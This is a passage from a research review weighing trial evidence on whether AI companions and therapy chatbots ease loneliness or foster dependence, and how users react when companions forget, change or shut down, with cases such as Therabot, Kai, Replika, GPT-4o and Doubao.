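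The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Neither the assigned voice nor the assigned topic significantly affected any of them. But people who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, saw less of other people, and reported more dependence and problematic use. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* mentions only the finding about time spent with ChatGPT, which, unlike the finding about voice and topic, is not based on random assignment.

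Random assignment shows cause and effect only for differences between the assigned groups, and nobody in this trial was assigned to talk for longer. Suppose two participants both get the neutral voice and personal topics. One of them goes through a breakup in the second week, talks to ChatGPT for an hour every night, and finishes the month lonelier and more attached to it than the other. ChatGPT might have made her worse, done nothing, or kept her from feeling worse still. Adjusting for how lonely she was at the start would not account for the breakup, which came later.

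The associations were also small, with coefficients no larger than 0.06. Across all the groups, people became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with others, but every group used a chatbot, so the study cannot show whether ChatGPT caused these changes. Longer studies of people's own habits cannot establish cause either. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), for example, links sustained companionship to lower wellbeing through less contact with people, but its participants chose how much to use a companion.

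The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI trial contradicts Kirk and colleagues less than it first appears to. An engaging voice is a milder change than a steering vector that runs from cold to affectionate. Kirk and colleagues' main comparison also left out the model's usual manner, so some of the difference they found may have come from the coldness of the relationship-avoiding versions. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI trial had only about 109 people in each of its nine combinations of voice and topic, so small effects were hard to detect. The disagreement about personal topics is harder to explain, though the trials used different questions and Kirk's participants were comparing a personal chat with a policy debate.

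### What chatbots do for loneliness

Experiments also show that chatbots can comfort people, at least briefly. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports the comparison with YouTube and human strangers mentioned earlier. Loneliness fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation after 15 minutes with the chatbot, and by almost exactly as much after talking to a person. Loneliness rose slightly among people who did nothing. The fall after YouTube was smaller and could have been due to chance.

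These groups were small, with 54 people talking to the chatbot and 46 to a person. The researchers excluded about half of the recruits, mostly for misreading a question about the survey, but the results were similar when these people were included. Participants also underestimated how much less lonely the chatbot would make them feel. The researchers had told the underlying model that its character could talk for hours without stopping, but every conversation ended after 15 minutes, so the experiment could not show what happens when people talk to such a chatbot for hours.

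In the team's week-long study, described earlier, each session brought relief, but the relief did not build up over time. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a longer trial at the University of British Columbia. Researchers assigned 296 first-year students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. According to 404 Media, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the other groups. Only the drop among students who texted a peer was statistically significant.

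Sam improved students' moods more than journaling did. It also expressed more empathy than the human partners, and students sent about as many messages to Sam as to a person. If lonely people needed only patience and sympathy, Sam should have done better.

Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that students who talked to the chatbot missed the chance to give something back. Students were more likely to return a person's care than a chatbot's. Drawing on research on human relationships, Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) argue similarly in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* that people benefit from making sacrifices for a partner, and that a chatbot has no real needs for them to meet. The trial did not test this explanation, because it did not vary how much students could do for their partners. A simpler possible explanation is that the human partner was another newcomer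 on the same campus and so might become a friend.

The result may not apply to people with fewer opportunities to meet others, such as the 85-year-old widow described earlier. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, points out that students are surrounded by possible friends and that companions could still be valuable for isolated older people.

Guingrich and Graziano found no significant overall effect of Replika on loneliness. They assigned 183 American adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks on either Replika or word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups also did not differ significantly in social health or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. This does not show that Replika helped, and a trial of this size could have missed a small benefit or harm.

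Zohar and colleagues suggest that a companion might dull loneliness as a snack dulls hunger, and so remove the urge to see people. In this trial, people assigned to Replika wanted company and support more than the word-game players did after one week and after two, which is the opposite of what the hunger comparison predicts. However, the difference had disappeared by the third week, and people who want company don't necessarily seek it.

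Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial ended, 22% of respondents from the Replika group said they had kept using it, compared with 62% of respondents from the word-game group who had kept playing. Ten minutes a day with a companion evidently does not make most people dependent on it. In the Canadian trial, too, students with a human partner were the most likely to continue, though more continued with Sam than with the journal.

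But participants in both trials had agreed to do whatever activity they were assigned. Someone who downloads Replika at a low point in her life has a reason to keep using it that a paid participant lacks. The results are therefore better evidence of how easily dependence starts in the general population than of how it develops in the people most drawn to companions.

### How much contact did the trials allow?

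None of these experiments tested the effect of unlimited access, the feature that makes AI companions unusual. Researchers either fixed the amount of contact or set a minimum and recorded how much extra contact people chose.

| Trial | What chance decided | Time with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth, topic and memory | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday for four weeks, or one session |
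| MIT Media Lab and OpenAI | Text or voice, and topic | At least 5 minutes a day for four weeks |
| De Freitas and colleagues, short study | Chatbot, person, YouTube or nothing | 15 minutes, once |
| UBC Psychology | Chatbot, fellow student or journal | At least one exchange a day for two weeks |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | At least 10 minutes a day for three weeks |

In the daily conversations of Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, each participant talked to the chatbot for at most three hours and 20 minutes in total. The teenager who spent 89 hours on Character.AI in a week averaged almost four times that in a day. If dependence develops only when people use a companion for hours, or only when they can reach it in the middle of the night, this trial would have missed it.

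Another difficulty is that researchers send reminders and offer bonuses to get participants to complete their sessions. Regular attendance is therefore not evidence of craving, because someone who would have lost interest after three days can keep talking for three weeks. The falling appeal in Kirk and colleagues' trial may partly reflect boredom with a required task.

Taking AI away from people who already use it avoids some of these problems. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, found that ChatGPT users became slightly less lonely when they gave up AI assistants for two weeks rather than one day, although most of them used AI mainly for practical tasks. Tests of restricted access are closer to the question of limits than trials with patients, which mostly test whether a therapy chatbot relieves symptoms.

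In the trial of limited and unlimited companions proposed earlier, researchers would need to let people use their version as much as they liked, then compare everyone offered one version with everyone offered the other. They would include people who hardly used it, as the Dutch researchers did with out-of-hours calls. Comparing only the heavy users in each group would repeat the problem in the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI trial, because people would again have chosen how much to use the companion.

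Such a trial would need to be large, because if only a few people in a hundred become dependent, the light users will dilute any difference between the groups. It would also need to last longer than four weeks, since one Lifeline caller's habit took five years to develop.

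## What do patients gain from a therapy chatbot that answers at any hour?

Several trials of therapy chatbots let people write as often as they liked, which is closer to real use than the fixed daily minutes in the companion trials. They also recruited people who were unwell or distressed. None of the trials described here compared an unlimited chatbot with a limited version of the same one, as the Dutch researchers did with therapists' out-of-hours calls.

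### The Therabot trial

Therabot is a generative chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College fine-tuned on therapy dialogues curated by experts and based mainly on cognitive behavioural therapy. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues tested it on 210 American adults and published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The participants had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one. The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to use the chatbot and 104 to a waiting list.

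Therabot prompted users every day for four weeks, and they could still write to it for another four weeks after the prompts stopped. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent appraisal, gives the main results.

| Problem | After four weeks with prompts | After four more weeks without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, average fall on a 27-point scale | 6.1 points with Therabot, 2.6 on the waiting list | 7.9 points with Therabot, 4.2 on the waiting list |
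| Generalised anxiety, advantage over the waiting list | 0.84 standard deviations | 0.79 standard deviations |
| Weight concerns, advantage over the waiting list | 0.82 standard deviations | 0.63 standard deviations |

These effects are large, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for anxiety at four weeks ran from 0.38 to 1.30, so the true benefit could be modest or very large.

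Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that Therabot users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for weight concerns. These percentages include improvement that would have happened without the chatbot. By the eighth week, depression scores among people on the waiting list had fallen more than half as much as those of Therabot users.

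Users spent an average of 6.18 hours with Therabot and sent it an average of 260 messages, though individual totals ranged from one message to 1,557. In their summary, Heinz and colleagues describe the 6.18 hours as a four-week total, but they also report that some people used the chatbot on as many as 60 days. Dartmouth counts the hours over the whole trial, which would make the average about 45 minutes a week.

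People in the study used the chatbot more at times when they tended to feel unwell, such as the middle of the night. According to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), they wrote to it at night about ways to deal with insomnia, and before situations that made them anxious. Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, had not expected people to treat it almost like a friend.

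Users also reported a strong therapeutic alliance, meaning trust in a therapist and agreement about their shared work. Their average score was 3.59 out of 5, similar to scores from patients in ordinary outpatient therapy. A high score could reflect a useful working relationship or the beginning of dependence, and the questionnaire was not designed to distinguish between the two.

### What a waiting list can't show

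Comparing Therabot with a waiting list accounts for people who would have recovered without help, but not for the effect of getting something new and expecting it to work. Participants knew which group they were in, and someone who has just been told to wait may feel discouraged or delay trying other ways of coping. Some of Therabot's advantage may therefore come from its users' hope, the daily attention they received, or disappointment in the waiting group.

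This comparison also cannot show which part of Therabot helped. Heinz and colleagues suggest that it succeeded because of its established therapy techniques, natural conversation and unrestricted access, but every Therabot user had all three. A version that was unavailable after midnight might have worked as well, or those conversations about insomnia might have been the most useful part.

The trial did not measure dependence. Its secondary outcomes were alliance, use and satisfaction, which a developer would hope to see rise but which could also rise in someone becoming dependent. People kept improving in the second month, after the daily prompts stopped, which is mildly reassuring. But they still had access to Therabot, so the trial can't show how they would have managed without it.

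### Trials with tougher comparisons

Therapy chatbots show a smaller advantage in trials where the comparison group also gets a self-help tool. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026), researchers from the company Limbic randomly assigned 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to either the company's chatbot app or a digital workbook that taught the same CBT course. Over six weeks, people opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but anxiety and depression fell by similar amounts in both groups.

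A conversation can hold people's attention for much longer without helping them get better, which matters for the argument about constant availability. McFadyen and colleagues found that anxiety improved more among people who chose the app's guided therapy sessions. Those people may have been more motivated to begin with, so the finding doesn't show that the sessions worked better.

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared a therapy chatbot called ChatMind with ordinary ChatGPT and with no treatment. They asked people in both chatbot groups to have three conversations a week for three weeks. On the main depression questionnaire, both groups improved by slightly less than half a standard deviation relative to the untreated group. The chatbot groups did not differ significantly from each other, and neither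 differed significantly from the untreated group on the other three measures. With 147 participants, the trial could have missed a moderate difference, but it gives no reason to think that ChatMind's therapeutic design added much.

The largest trial, reported in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), had the best results. The researchers randomly assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to a chatbot called Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. Students could message Kai at any time. At the end, anxiety was about two points lower on a 21-point scale in the Kai group than in either other group.

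More than half of that gap arose because the other students got worse. Average anxiety fell by 0.9 points with Kai and rose by about 1.2 points both in group therapy and on the waiting list. The trial took place during what Shoshani called a prolonged period of national stress, so Kai may mainly have protected students from a general rise in anxiety. Oddly, 12 sessions of group therapy did no more for anxiety than waiting. The therapy groups had about 20 members each, and individual therapy might have been a harder test. Shoshani is chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai, as Dolan (2026) notes in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*.

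Pooled results are more modest. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis, found an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations for depression across ten studies and almost none for anxiety across eight. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review that also found a modest benefit for depression, but in trials too weak to show whether the technology itself was responsible. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in which new and expectant mothers with access to a generative chatbot became no less anxious or depressed over a year.

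### After the prompts or the treatment stopped

The clearest test of whether patients have learned to cope alone is how they do after treatment ends. Few trials of generative chatbots have followed patients long enough to measure this.

| Trial | Comparison | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Heinz and colleagues (Therabot) | Waiting list | Benefit remained at eight weeks, with access but no prompts |
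| Shoshani and colleagues (Kai) | Group therapy and waiting list | Anxiety still lower three months after the 12-week course |
| McFadyen and colleagues (Limbic) | Digital workbook | No overall difference in symptoms over six weeks of use |
| Kuta and colleagues (ChatMind) | ChatGPT and no treatment | No difference from ChatGPT after three weeks of use |

The Kai result is the most encouraging. Three months after the course ended, students who had used Kai still scored about 1.6 points lower on anxiety than those who had been in group therapy. But only 64% of participants responded to that follow-up, and the guided exercises stayed available throughout the study, so the students still had some support.

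An older meta-analysis, published by Zhong and colleagues in 2024, had less encouraging results. It pooled 18 trials with 3,477 participants and found small benefits that peaked at about eight weeks and were no longer substantial at a three-month follow-up, according to *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026). Many of the chatbots tested by then followed scripts, so newer ones might do better. Benefits could also fade this way after a short course of any treatment, so the fading need not mean that users had become dependent.

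Mirai So and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI feedback improved an online CBT course. People who got the feedback were more likely to take part each week, and at follow-up only the version of the course with AI still differed from the control group. Empathic feedback, but not advice, predicted whether people kept going. That link is exploratory, and people who were already keeping up may have triggered more empathic messages.

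### Lonely students used Kai twice as much

The Kai trial also has the best data on people considered vulnerable in the attachment research. The loneliest students spent about 124 minutes a week with Kai, compared with 61 minutes for the least lonely. Lonelier students also improved more, with anxiety falling by 2.9 points relative to the waiting list, compared with 1.1 points among less lonely students. Students with anxious or avoidant attachment benefited more as well.

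Students who sent more messages improved more on every outcome, even after Shoshani and colleagues adjusted for initial symptoms. In the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI trial, by contrast, heavier users ended up lonelier. People in both trials chose how much to talk, and students who found Kai's exercises helpful had a reason to come back, while those who got nothing from it probably stopped. The result still counts against treating heavy use as a sign of harm.

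An earlier paper, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues' *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, appears to cover the same trial. It found that people who felt a stronger alliance with Kai tended to use it more and improve more. If the bond helps people engage with the therapy, a developer who weakened it to prevent dependence might also make the treatment less effective.

The trial measured symptoms, wellbeing and life satisfaction, but not dependence. Dolan reports that people who used Kai became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy, which bears on whether chatbots replace other help. These users may have felt well enough not to need therapy, or they may have settled for Kai when a therapist could have helped more. Asking the students who were still unwell at three months whether they had looked for a therapist would help to separate these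 explanations.

### Do chatbots seem more compassionate than trained people?

Therapy chatbots appeal to patients partly because they sound kind, and in blind comparisons they often sound kinder than professionals. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) ran four experiments with 556 people. Participants read short accounts of good and bad personal experiences, then rated replies written by AI and by people. On average, they rated the AI's replies about 16% more compassionate and preferred them 68% of the time. They also rated the AI's replies more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, and still favored the AI when they knew who had written each reply. Inzlicht later co-wrote the argument against frictionless AI.

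Howcroft and colleagues (2025) pooled 13 comparisons of chatbots with health professionals and found that the chatbots were rated 0.87 standard deviations higher for empathy. This is a large difference, but most of the raters were not the patients concerned, and the studies mostly compared written replies, so a nurse would get no credit for sitting down beside a frightened patient.

Ayers and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to 195 medical questions on Reddit with answers that doctors had posted there. Health professionals rated 45% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors'. Length may explain some of the gap, since ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words, while the doctors, who were writing in their own time, averaged 52.

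Therapy also takes more than sounding compassionate. In *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions but struggle*, Dolan (2026) describes psychologists who scored a chatbot's sessions on a scale designed for human therapists. The chatbot showed a lot of empathy but did not consistently adapt CBT techniques to the individual. The payroll clerk might therefore get warm replies about her fear when she needs someone to suggest that she stop asking.

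### Compassion fatigue

Human helpers can develop compassion fatigue, a declining ability to feel for others after long exposure to their suffering, which overlaps with burnout. O'Connor, Muller Neff and Pitman (2018) combined 62 studies of burnout in mental health professionals and estimated that 40% had high levels of emotional exhaustion.

Delgadillo, Saxon and Barkham (2018) studied 49 therapists in England and 2,223 of their patients. Patients whose therapists felt more disengaged from their work had poorer results for depression and anxiety. The disengagement may have harmed the patients, but this is a correlation, so poor results could also have discouraged the therapists.

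A chatbot has no such decline. But fatigue does not explain the compassion ratings, because the experiments compared single written replies and did not follow responders through a long shift. The difference might be greater at 4 a.m. on a busy helpline, but these studies did not test that.

### The same words count for less from a machine

People value an empathetic message less when they think AI wrote it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants described an emotional situation and received an AI-generated reply, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written it. Those participants found the reply more empathetic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. Even they valued it less if they suspected that AI had helped.

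This is compatible with the results of the study with crisis responders. Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared different replies, and the AI's were rated higher even when labelled as AI, whereas Rubin and colleagues kept the words the same and changed only the label. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found both effects in people who received replies about their own situations. AI messages made them feel more heard than human messages did, but learning that a message came from AI made them feel less heard.

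In Rubin and colleagues' studies, people discounted replies labeled as AI most when the replies expressed shared feeling and care. They may miss the effort a partner shows by getting out of bed. The label matters less when a chatbot teaches a skill, since instructions for a breathing exercise work equally well whoever wrote them. Therabot's users knew it was AI and still reported an alliance comparable to that with a human therapist, so the discount evidently doesn't keep people from forming a working bond.

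### Therapy plans for its own ending

Therapists expect their patients to stop needing them. In the last phase of treatment, therapist and patient review what has changed, practise the skills that helped, and plan for setbacks. Appointments may become less frequent before they stop. Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists must end therapy when a client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit or is being harmed by it.

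The end of therapy can hurt even when it is planned. Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, cite interviews in which clients who had agreed on the ending felt prepared and saw it as natural, while clients whose counsellor imposed it felt disappointed and worried. Many mental health chatbots have no planned ending phase. Kelly and colleagues use "AI-DICE" for the distress, grief or anxiety that may follow when a mental health AI suddenly ends or gets worse.

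They propose that developers plan the ending before anyone starts using the chatbot. Users would learn at the outset how long the service will last and what support will follow. The chatbot would "scaffold then fade", giving structured help at first and gradually handing responsibility to the user. With the clerk, it might first lead her through an exercise for worry, later ask her to choose one, and eventually reply less often while she keeps her own record. She could set the pace of the taper. At the end, she would have a summary of her progress, a coping plan and details of local services. People at risk of suicide would get a longer taper and, where possible, help from a human.

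This plan fits Winnicott's account, but telling users at the start that the chatbot is temporary could stop them from forming the alliance that makes it useful. Kelly and colleagues reply that fewer people drop out of time-limited therapies than open-ended ones, perhaps because a deadline encourages them to work.

Despite their detailed plan for stopping, Kelly and colleagues think long-term access may be better than even the best-designed ending. A patient might finish therapy but keep the chatbot, which could alert the therapist to signs of a relapse. The patient and therapist would decide this together. Keeping the chatbot is largely compatible with the plan for stopping, because it would still teach the patient to need it less. Kelly and colleagues do not regard availability itself as the main danger.

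Kelly and colleagues say their model still needs validation, and the benefits of planned endings are untested. Their argument draws on human therapy, where the patient loses a person, and on research into gaming and social media. A trial could randomly assign people who had finished a course of therapy with a chatbot to keep it, taper off it or lose it on a fixed date. If people who kept it coped no better during a relapse than those who tapered off, the case for continued access would be weaker.

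### How much applies to AI companions?

These trials are good evidence that some groups of distressed adults can have access to a chatbot at all hours for weeks and improve on average. They also make it unlikely that such access quickly harms most of these people. But a small group of users could have become dependent without much effect on the averages, and nobody measured dependence.

The benefits are harder to extend to companions. Staff reviewed Therabot's replies after it sent them, and contacted users 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate response, or about once for every 900 messages users sent. A companion company with millions of users could not easily match this supervision. Heinz said that no generative AI was ready to work fully on its own in mental health. His team also pointed out that companion chatbots have not been trained or evaluated to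 treat clinical symptoms, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

Therabot users had a problem to work on and used the chatbot for less than an hour a week, while someone may use a companion for hours because they enjoy the conversation. The loneliness trials with students and other adults are a better guide to companion use, and they found smaller or shorter-lived benefits.

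The two kinds of product overlap, however. Kai offers open conversation alongside its exercises, and its trial registration, ISRCTN's *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion compared to traditional therapeutic approaches*, calls it a companion. ChatGPT did about as well as ChatMind when people used it three times a week to talk about what was bothering them. If that result holds up in a larger trial, how people use a chatbot may matter more than whether its developer calls it therapy.

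## What happens when a companion forgets, changes or goes offline?

Through faults, updates and closures, companies fairly often take away a chatbot that people have relied on for months. Researchers rarely do this themselves, so they can learn from these interruptions as natural experiments, which are events that change people's circumstances without a researcher arranging them. Different interruptions remove different things, so comparing them can show what users had come to rely on.

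| Interruption | What users lose | What usually remains |
|---|---|---|
| Memory failure | Some of their shared history | The companion's manner, and replies at any hour |
| Update | The companion's familiar manner, or some kinds of conversation | Saved chats, and replies at any hour |
| Outage | All replies, for minutes or hours | Everything else, once the service returns |
| Closure | The companion itself | Whatever records users managed to save |

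Only an outage interrupts a companion's constant availability without changing anything else about it. Outages therefore provide the most direct evidence on whether that availability is a hazard, but researchers have published much more about updates and closures.

### How companion memory works

A language model does not normally learn from a conversation as it happens. Each time the payroll clerk sends a message, the app gives the model instructions about the companion's character, the latest part of the conversation and perhaps some notes about her. All of this must fit in the context window, which is the largest amount of text the model can take in at once. Over a long relationship, the messages eventually exceed that limit, so the app has to drop the oldest ones or replace them with a summary.

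To remember more, an app can store a short list of facts, such as "works in payroll" and "has a sister", and add it to the text the model reads each time. It can also search old conversations for passages that resemble the new message and add the closest matches, which engineers call retrieval.

Stored facts go out of date, and the app may never save the one that matters. Retrieval favours passages that resemble the new message, even when a different one would be more useful. If the clerk writes "I'm scared again", the search may bring back three other nights when she was scared and miss the afternoon when a colleague told her that such mistakes are common. The search also finds a few similar passages without counting them all, so the companion may not detect that this is the ninth night.

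A companion's manner comes mostly from the model and its instructions, so after an update it may sound like a different person even if it still has saved details, such as the name of a user's sister.

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory made little difference to how much participants liked the chatbot, but the participants had known it for a month at most. Some people in longer relationships with a companion work hard to maintain a shared history.

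### A responsive present and a shared past

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* draws on 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts, apparently by teenagers. The researchers think the three things in the title make a chatbot feel like a partner in a relationship: its replies fit what the user has just written, earlier conversations still matter, and its stable personality makes it seem that somebody is there.

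A companion can forget or change even while it still replies whenever the user likes. One user kept reminding a character of their history, but it kept forgetting. After a model changed, another user wanted back the character's particular wording, emojis and excited punctuation, and someone else described a character as dead.

Other users lost access altogether or feared losing it. One woke up to find the site down and had a panic attack. Another could not bear to wait for access to return and built a replacement with an AI coding tool. A third kept renewing a subscription because the thought of losing the companion was unbearable.

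Some users tried to protect themselves by copying old conversations into a new account, where they could continue with the same characters. But one user thought that a character recreated on another service would not feel like the same companion.

These accounts show how an interruption can feel, but not how common that reaction is, because the researchers searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse, then had a language model pick out quotations with an emphasis on dependence. They also note that an outage doesn't necessarily upset everyone. The panic attack is a clear case of separation distress, but it doesn't show whether that user had lost control of the habit or given up other support.

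### Mourning a changed companion

Two updates affected enough people at once for researchers to measure the response. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The change also applied to adults outside Italy, some of whom felt romantically rejected. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many users valued for its warmth, with GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less flattering.

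*Mourning the loss of AI companions* (De Freitas et al., Nature Human Behaviour, 2026) studied both events using 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, from the 30 days before and after each update. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common. Among posts about losing an attachment, roughly 20% on the Replika forums and 15% on the ChatGPT forums mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

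The percentages count posts. Upset users probably posted more than usual after the updates, while contented users had little new to report, so the figures don't mean that another quarter of Replika's users became unhappy. Words such as "depressed" in the posts are not diagnoses. For Replika, the rise in negative posts lasted close to a month, about as long as the researchers looked.

The rise may have been smaller among ChatGPT users because OpenAI had publicised GPT-5 beforehand, while Replika's change came without notice. But it could also be because far fewer people use ChatGPT for romance, or because OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying users within days.

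The team also surveyed Replika users shortly after the update. According to Smith and colleagues, those who felt more strongly that their companion's identity had changed mourned more and reported worse mental health. That feeling could have affected users' mental health or been affected by it. *Lessons from an app update at Replika AI* (2024), an earlier working paper by De Freitas's team, reports experiments that support the link between a perceived change of identity and mourning.

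In the survey mentioned earlier, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology but less than a pet. The survey also tested whether by "mourning" they just meant disappointment. De Freitas reports that they did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing the companion than by losing a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car, so the companion seems to have mattered to them in a way that a good product does not. But these were predictions, and research on romantic breakups has found that people overestimate how upset they will be.

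Replika and ChatGPT still replied at any hour after their updates, but people mourned because they wanted replies from one particular companion.

### The campaign to save GPT-4o

GPT-4o's return in August 2025 was temporary. OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The company said that by then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day, and that newer models let people adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm.

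Campaigners said the 0.1% figure was misleading because free users could not select GPT-4o and ChatGPT kept switching paying users to newer models. Even if the figure was right, it could mean several hundred thousand people, since ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users the previous October.

The campaign has continued since OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. More than 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters on 28 February, bringing hundreds of paper cranes. By 11 October, the main petition had 23,930 signatures. Campaigners first demanded GPT-4o's return. They later asked OpenAI to stop passing sensitive conversations to a different model without telling users, and then to release GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that others could run it. Some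 would now settle for a promise not to delete the model.

Not everyone who signed was attached to GPT-4o as a companion. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a study in which Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) reports Lai's finding that some people depended on the model for practical tasks and others saw it as an irreplaceable companion. Users' judgements of the change also depended on whether they had a choice about switching.

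Some people have kept using GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, a service that lets developers build its models into other programs. OpenAI scheduled the earliest API version for removal on 23 October and will remove the rest on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o in 2025 may have helped to keep the campaign going. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that when a companion changes or disappears, users who think this is reversible tend to keep trying to rescue it, while those who see it as final are more likely to move towards acceptance. GPT-4o had come back once, so its users had reason to think it could come back again.

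### What outages could show

Evidence about outages consists mostly of individual stories, like the panic attack and the home-made replacement, but a large survey gives some idea of how people react to several days without their chatbot. About 35% of respondents, and 50% of those who used social chatbots, said they missed it, which is a far milder reaction than panic.

The number of posts in companion forums during an outage is a poor measure of users' distress. Many people post just to ask whether the site is down for everyone, and the count misses those who go to bed or ring a friend instead.

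Companies could do better with their own records, by comparing each user's behaviour after an outage with the same person's behaviour on an ordinary day. An outage that starts at 2 a.m. in London starts at 6 p.m. in Los Angeles, so comparing users in the two cities could show whether losing a companion in the middle of the night is worse than losing it in the early evening. The records would show how soon the clerk came back and how much she wrote, but somebody would have to ask her whether she had slept or called her sister.

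### Does a warning make it easier?

Users of the companion app Soulmate knew that it was about to shut down and had time to say goodbye. According to Scientific American, the researcher Jaime Banks saw them discussing the shutdown online and got ethics approval for a study in about 24 hours. Many of the 58 participants were in deep grief, although they understood that the companion was not a real person. Some described the loss as a death, and others as the companion's departure, deletion or murder.

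A larger closure took place in China in July 2026. Doubao, the general assistant that most of the older companion users in Guangzhou had chosen, announced on 4 July that it would end its user-built agents on 15 July. Users had designed a personality and role for each of these characters. For *After the lights go out*, Ling and Zou (2026) collected posts on the social network Weibo about the closure and followed 114 accounts that posted both before and after it.

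Between the announcement and the closure, about 43% of these accounts' posts opposed the decision or made similar demands of the company. About 20% discussed saving records, 13% discussed moving the character elsewhere, and fewer than 2% discussed replacing it with another AI service. Doubao's ordinary assistant was still available. As with Replika and GPT-4o, many users wanted a particular character more than just any chatbot.

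Accounts that used more relational language before the closure, such as farewells or mentions of a shared history, later posted more about saving records and rebuilding the character. The posts cannot show how individuals felt, because Ling and Zou included reposts, quotations and a few media accounts. They also used search terms that favoured posts about relationships and saving characters, and stopped collecting posts on 26 July. They did not measure whether the 11 days' notice made the loss easier.

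*我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天*, an interview by 姜 (2026), suggests one reason why it might not. Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong, had an AI boyfriend called Ai Rui on one of the platforms that closed their agents that day. She knew the date, but she was working until nearly one in the morning and never thought seriously about how they would part. On the last evening they discussed dinner, and he asked for her beef stew. She told him to wait until she got home, but the message failed to send because the platform had already deleted him. A month later she was still distracted, and at night she fell asleep rereading their conversations. Nobody knew about her loss because she had kept the relationship secret.

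Notice gave people time to save what they could, but some still grieved. Neither closure had a comparison group of users who got no warning, so we can't tell whether the warning softened the loss. Losing everything on a set date is also very different from the gradual, planned ending that Kelly and colleagues propose for therapy chatbots, or from a companion that closes every midnight and returns at breakfast with the same character and memories. Cheng Yu's experience is therefore poor evidence about how much a regular closing time would hurt.

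### Does grief mean the bond was harmful?

The research on these losses is still thin. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review by Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), covers 14 studies, half of them purely qualitative. Three of the studies examined ordinary use or imagined losses, not actual disruptions. The accounts of depression, insomnia and withdrawal came largely from interviews and online posts, not clinical diagnoses. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues conclude that the evidence shows associations but cannot establish cause.

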